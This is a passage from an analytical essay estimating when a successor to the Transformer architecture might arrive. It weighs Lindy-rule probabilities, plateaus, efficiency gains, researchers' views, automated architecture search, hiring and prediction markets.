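| 27 | 75% |
| 81 | 90% |

The median wait is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it ends within three. Three years is less than half the median because the distribution has a long tail. A 95 per cent interval would run from just under three months to 351 years. Alexander also applies the rule to deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He gets a median wait of 16 years for another advance of that size and a 25 per cent chance of one within about five.

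Under this rule, the chance that a successor arrives in the coming year falls the longer the Transformer leads. That chance is 1/(*t* + 1), which is 10 per cent now and will be 5 per cent in 2036 if the Transformer still leads then. Anyone who thinks that accumulating small gains point to a coming change expects the yearly chance to rise as the architecture ages.

### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

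The figure changes with the event from which one starts counting.

| Starting event | Years until October 2026 | Chance of a successor within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in a translation network, September 2014 | 12 | 20% |
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | 9.3 | 24% |
| BERT, October 2018 | 8 | 27% |
| Transformers at 57% of training on Google's AI chips, October 2022 | 4 | 43% |

A forecast should count from the same kind of event as the one it predicts. Counting from the Transformer's invention gives the chance that somebody will invent a successor, which the field might not notice for a while. In July 2017, when the Transformer was a month old, most researchers would not yet have recognized it as the LSTM's successor. A forecast of when most leading systems will switch should count from when they last switched, which gives a higher chance because that happened more recently.

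Before the last change of architecture, the forecast depended heavily on which starting date the forecaster chose, and the rule allowed more than one. In June 2016, a forecaster who counted from the LSTM's invention in 1997 would have given a successor a 5 per cent chance of appearing within a year. A forecaster who counted from September 2014, when LSTMs first translated whole sentences by themselves, would have given it a 36 per cent chance.

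The formula also follows from a different assumption, that changes of architecture arrive at some constant average rate and that every value of this rate was equally plausible at the outset. This version has room for more evidence. If a field has seen *n* changes in *t* years, the chance of none in the next *s* years is

(*t* / (*t* + *s*))^(*n* + 1)

Alexander's figure is based on a record of nine years with no change of architecture. A record that begins with the LSTM translator of September 2014 covers 12 years and one change, which gives a 36 per cent chance of another change within three years and a median wait of five years. A record that begins in 1997 covers 29 years and one change, which lowers the three-year chance to 18 per cent. Including one earlier change can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on where the record begins.

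Alexander considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first, so the next advance should take longer. He answers that fields also gain researchers as they age, which in practice keeps the gaps between advances about constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems will soon help with the research, he regards the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait.

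Measuring the Transformer's age in researcher-years could change the forecast. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent a year (an invented figure). The next three years will then contain nine tenths as much work as the past nine, so the chance of a successor within three years rises to 47 per cent and the median wait falls to about 3.2 years. This calculation counts every researcher as part of the search, but Jones complains that most of them are refining the Transformer. If the number looking elsewhere has stayed the same, calendar years are the better measure.

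Alexander expects companies to adopt a successor quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which the large laboratories have now done. Moonshot went from *Kimi Linear* to the much larger Kimi K3 in nine months, which gives his view some support, but that change replaced only some of the layers.

### Adding a plateau to the estimate

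A probability of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. A forecaster who sees a plateau should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how common plateaus are shortly before a new architecture overtakes the dominant one, divided by how common they are at other times.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of a successor within three years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 62.5% |

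The Transformer's record makes a ratio as high as 5 hard to defend. If its plateau in gains at a fixed size began with Google's study of February 2021, the plateau has covered about 61 per cent of the time since June 2017. If no successor is close, plateaus have therefore been present 61 per cent of the time without an overtaking soon after. Even if every past overtaking had followed a plateau, the ratio would be at most 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6, and the chance of a successor would be 35 per cent.

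If a successor arrives by 2029, the past three years will count as the run-up to it. Counting them this way raises the limit on the ratio to about 2.4 and the chance to 44 per cent, but it assumes the outcome that the calculation is supposed to predict. Both limits also come from a single architecture, and other architectures may spend less of their time on a plateau.

Adjusting the Lindy estimate for small gains also risks counting the same evidence twice, because gains on a fixed benchmark tend to shrink as an architecture ages, and the estimate already uses the Transformer's age. The ratio should therefore compare architectures of about the same age. If nearly all nine-year-old architectures show small gains, seeing them in the Transformer should hardly change the estimate.

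### Small architectural gains and fast total progress

The best systems are still improving. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, and the leading score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose slightly faster than that between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

Most of this progress seems to come from outside the basic design. Rodriguez (2026, *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*) observes that the release notes of almost any leading model still describe a Transformer, often with a mixture of experts, but emphasise better data, longer context, stronger reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), tools and memory. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams gain more from aerodynamics, tyres and strategy than from rethinking the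 four wheels and engine. Release notes are an imperfect guide, though, because a company that keeps its architecture secret won't disclose changes to it.

Ho and colleagues estimate that, up to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months. That is equivalent to 1.5 doublings of computation a year, while training budgets grew fourfold a year, or two doublings. By this rough calculation, larger budgets supplied 57 per cent of the yearly growth in effective computation and better methods 43 per cent. Architecture accounts for only part of the methods' share. The estimates cover text prediction, so they leave out most of what reinforcement learning has added since.

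Even training larger models on more text may be yielding smaller gains. According to Dubach, OpenAI's model Orion matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training and gained little from the rest, so the company released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. Developers then found large improvements through reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before answering. These methods kept the Transformer, so a forecaster in early 2025 who took Orion as evidence that a new architecture was due would have missed them.

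Alexander thinks the next change of architecture depends on whether scaling still works. In his view, new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an old approach stopped turning scale into results efficiently. He thinks the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing alternatives while language models still improve with scale. If improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it left off. On this view, the sign of a coming change is a stall in the progress of whole systems, not a run of small architectural gains.

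History only partly supports this argument. Recurrent translation models were still improving quickly when the Transformer beat them, and companies adopted hybrids while language models were making fast progress. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's own 25 per cent estimate. If laboratories wait for scaling to fail before they switch, the chance of a switch within three years is mostly the chance that scaling fails in that time, and the Transformer's age is a poor guide to that.

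### The case for a new architecture

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects another architecture to bring as large a gain as Transformers did over LSTMs. He said so on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, when asked which underrated area of research might suddenly take off. He added that AI models are now clever enough to help find such an architecture. Gary Marcus transcribed the prediction in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and took it as an admission that scaling would not lead to AGI.

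The rest of the talk does not support that reading. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman told the same audience that second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. At another Stanford talk, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". He evidently expects a better architecture but does not think progress depends on it.

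His comparison gives a rough idea of how large the gain from a new architecture might be, but not when it will come. LSTMs are estimated to need about 7 to 77 times as much computation as Transformers for the same performance. If training budgets grow fourfold a year, a new saving of that size would be worth between 1.4 and 3.1 years of budget growth. Any company would want that saving, but one with enough money could get the same benefit by waiting for its budget to grow.

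Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that scaling language models will produce human-level AI. His alternative, according to Transformer, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). While a generative model predicts the next word or pixel, JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts that, so it can ignore details that don't matter. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company AMI Labs wants to build such models of cause and effect and use them for planning.

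Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a different training task, and V-JEPA 2 uses Vision Transformers. LeCun could therefore be right about language models without anything replacing the Transformer. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time, may not count as a new architecture either. Dubach calls them the "wild card" among possible successors, but his main example, LLaDA, uses a Transformer.

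Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now a return to research "just with big computers". One of his reasons, quoted by Dubach, is that the supply of training text has stopped growing because there is only one internet. A new architecture would relieve this shortage only by learning more from the same text. Rodriguez agrees that research has returned, but thinks much of it is now large-scale engineering around the Transformer.

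Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini, have founded Core Automation to build models that keep learning after release, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). They point out that a current model can use new information in its context but loses it when the conversation ends. Developers can retrain the weights instead, but this takes a lot of data and can damage earlier abilities. Tworek wants the architecture itself to include a way to learn from new experience.

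Anil objects that a Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a hundred, before it must produce output. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, because each extra token brings another pass through the network, but hard problems then take a long time. He regards the method as a patch. A Google DeepMind paper, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, makes a related criticism, summarised in 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). A Transformer can look back at everything in its context but does not naturally maintain a changing internal state, so it may give contradictory hints in a number-guessing game.

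These are good reasons to think a better design is possible, but they are little help in predicting when one will arrive. Tworek's own record on timing is poor, since in 2024 he thought large-scale reinforcement learning might bring AGI in 2025. He and Anil say the next architecture need not discard the Transformer entirely. If they succeed, the result could be another hybrid, and a forecaster would again have to decide whether it counts as a change of architecture.

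Dubach expects hybrid architectures, based on mathematical proofs. One shows that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. Another shows that, for some tasks, every alternative that requires less computation has a theoretical disadvantage. Together these proofs favour hybrids. He also argues that language models are bound to hallucinate at some rate, but this is weaker support for a change of architecture because, as he describes it, the proof covers any calibrated language model.

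The quadratic cost was also known from the start, so it can explain why people look for alternatives but not why companies began to adopt them in 2025.

### Slow adoption and automated search

In a 2023 forum debate, the writer gwern defended networks that replace attention with simple fully connected layers, and gave reasons to expect a long wait. He argued that researchers had taken about seven years to find the minor adjustments that made such networks work well, and that residual connections had existed since about 1988 but were only reinvented in 2014. He said he would start to worry about his preferred design in about a decade. A more general architecture may also start with worse scores but improve faster with scale, so people neglect it in favour of whatever currently scores highest.

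His examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded, so they cannot show how often a neglected idea is not worth pursuing. They do suggest that a successor could be adopted decades after it is invented, in which case the next architecture may already be described in an old paper. Gwern also pointed out that the feed-forward layers' share of a Transformer's arithmetic had risen from 40 per cent at GPT-2's size to 80 per cent at GPT-3's, and wondered whether very large networks would need attention at all. But attention's share also depends on the length of the text, and the texts that models process have since become much longer.

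Dubach expects the search to speed up because AI systems now take part in it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a 630-line program that lets an AI agent change a model's training code, run a five-minute experiment, check the result and try again. Karpathy tried it on code he had already tuned carefully, and the agent found about 20 improvements that also worked in larger models. Together they improved his target measure by 11 per cent.

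That is good evidence that agents can find small gains, but weaker evidence that they can find a new architecture. Five-minute experiments favour changes that quickly help small models, and the ranking of these changes can reverse as models grow. An agent that can rewrite the whole program has more freedom than the automated search of 2015, which changed only recurrent cells, but it still has to recognise a good idea from early results. Refinements that are easy to find would also keep improving the Transformer, so automated search could make the Transformer harder to overtake as well as produce its successor.

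Dubach does not know whether the Transformer will remain dominant for two years or five. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an investors' conference that month, "We don't see a wall." Dubach thinks he was referring to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than larger and larger initial training runs. Both could be right, since a company can adopt a better architecture before the old one stops improving.

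### Money, hiring and prediction markets

Investors have put large sums behind researchers who want to move beyond today's models. According to Dubach, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has been valued at $32 billion with about 20 employees and no revenue. AMI Labs and Core Automation are other examples, although they differ over what needs replacing.

OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, who left Google in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, named him its lead for architecture research. His job covers both new architectures and further development of the Transformer, according to 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*. 字母榜 presents the move only as part of the search for the Transformer's successor. His record suits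 either task, since he helped invent the Transformer and also proposed the gated feed-forward layers that were among the few successful changes in Google's 2021 study.

Other hires suggest continued commitment to the dominant architecture. Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026 to set up a group that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up pre-training research. OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion in cash through 2029, largely because of the computing costs of current models, according to a Reuters report cited by The Stanford Daily. This figure can't be compared directly with a start-up's valuation, which is not a research budget, but it gives little sign that OpenAI is waiting for a different architecture before it spends.

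Like a plateau, investment and hiring help predict a change only if they are more common before one than at other times. Eight people, most of them already at Google, developed the Transformer, and no large new company had announced that it was looking for a replacement for the LSTM. Funding for all kinds of AI has grown since then, so funding for alternatives can rise even if investors don't think their chances have improved. Founders may also choose alternatives because they have to offer something that OpenAI and Google do not. The share of research money going to alternatives would be more informative than the total, but companies rarely publish that share.

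Funding could still bring a successor closer by paying for larger tests. According to 字母榜, Shazeer has said that changes that work in small models may fail at the largest scale, and that techniques that help separately may not work together. A researcher with access to OpenAI's computers can discover such failures sooner than most start-ups can. Shazeer's appointment may therefore matter more for the experiments it makes possible than as a sign that OpenAI expects a change of architecture.

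Prediction markets are little help in predicting the date. In April 2026, traders gave Rush a 36 per cent chance of winning his bet against the Transformer, while the Lindy formula gives about a 7 per cent chance of a successor in the eight or nine months then remaining. The bet's loose wording probably accounts for most of the difference. A question with a measurable threshold would avoid this problem, such as whether the highest-ranked open model at the end of 2029 will have any layer that attends to individual earlier words.
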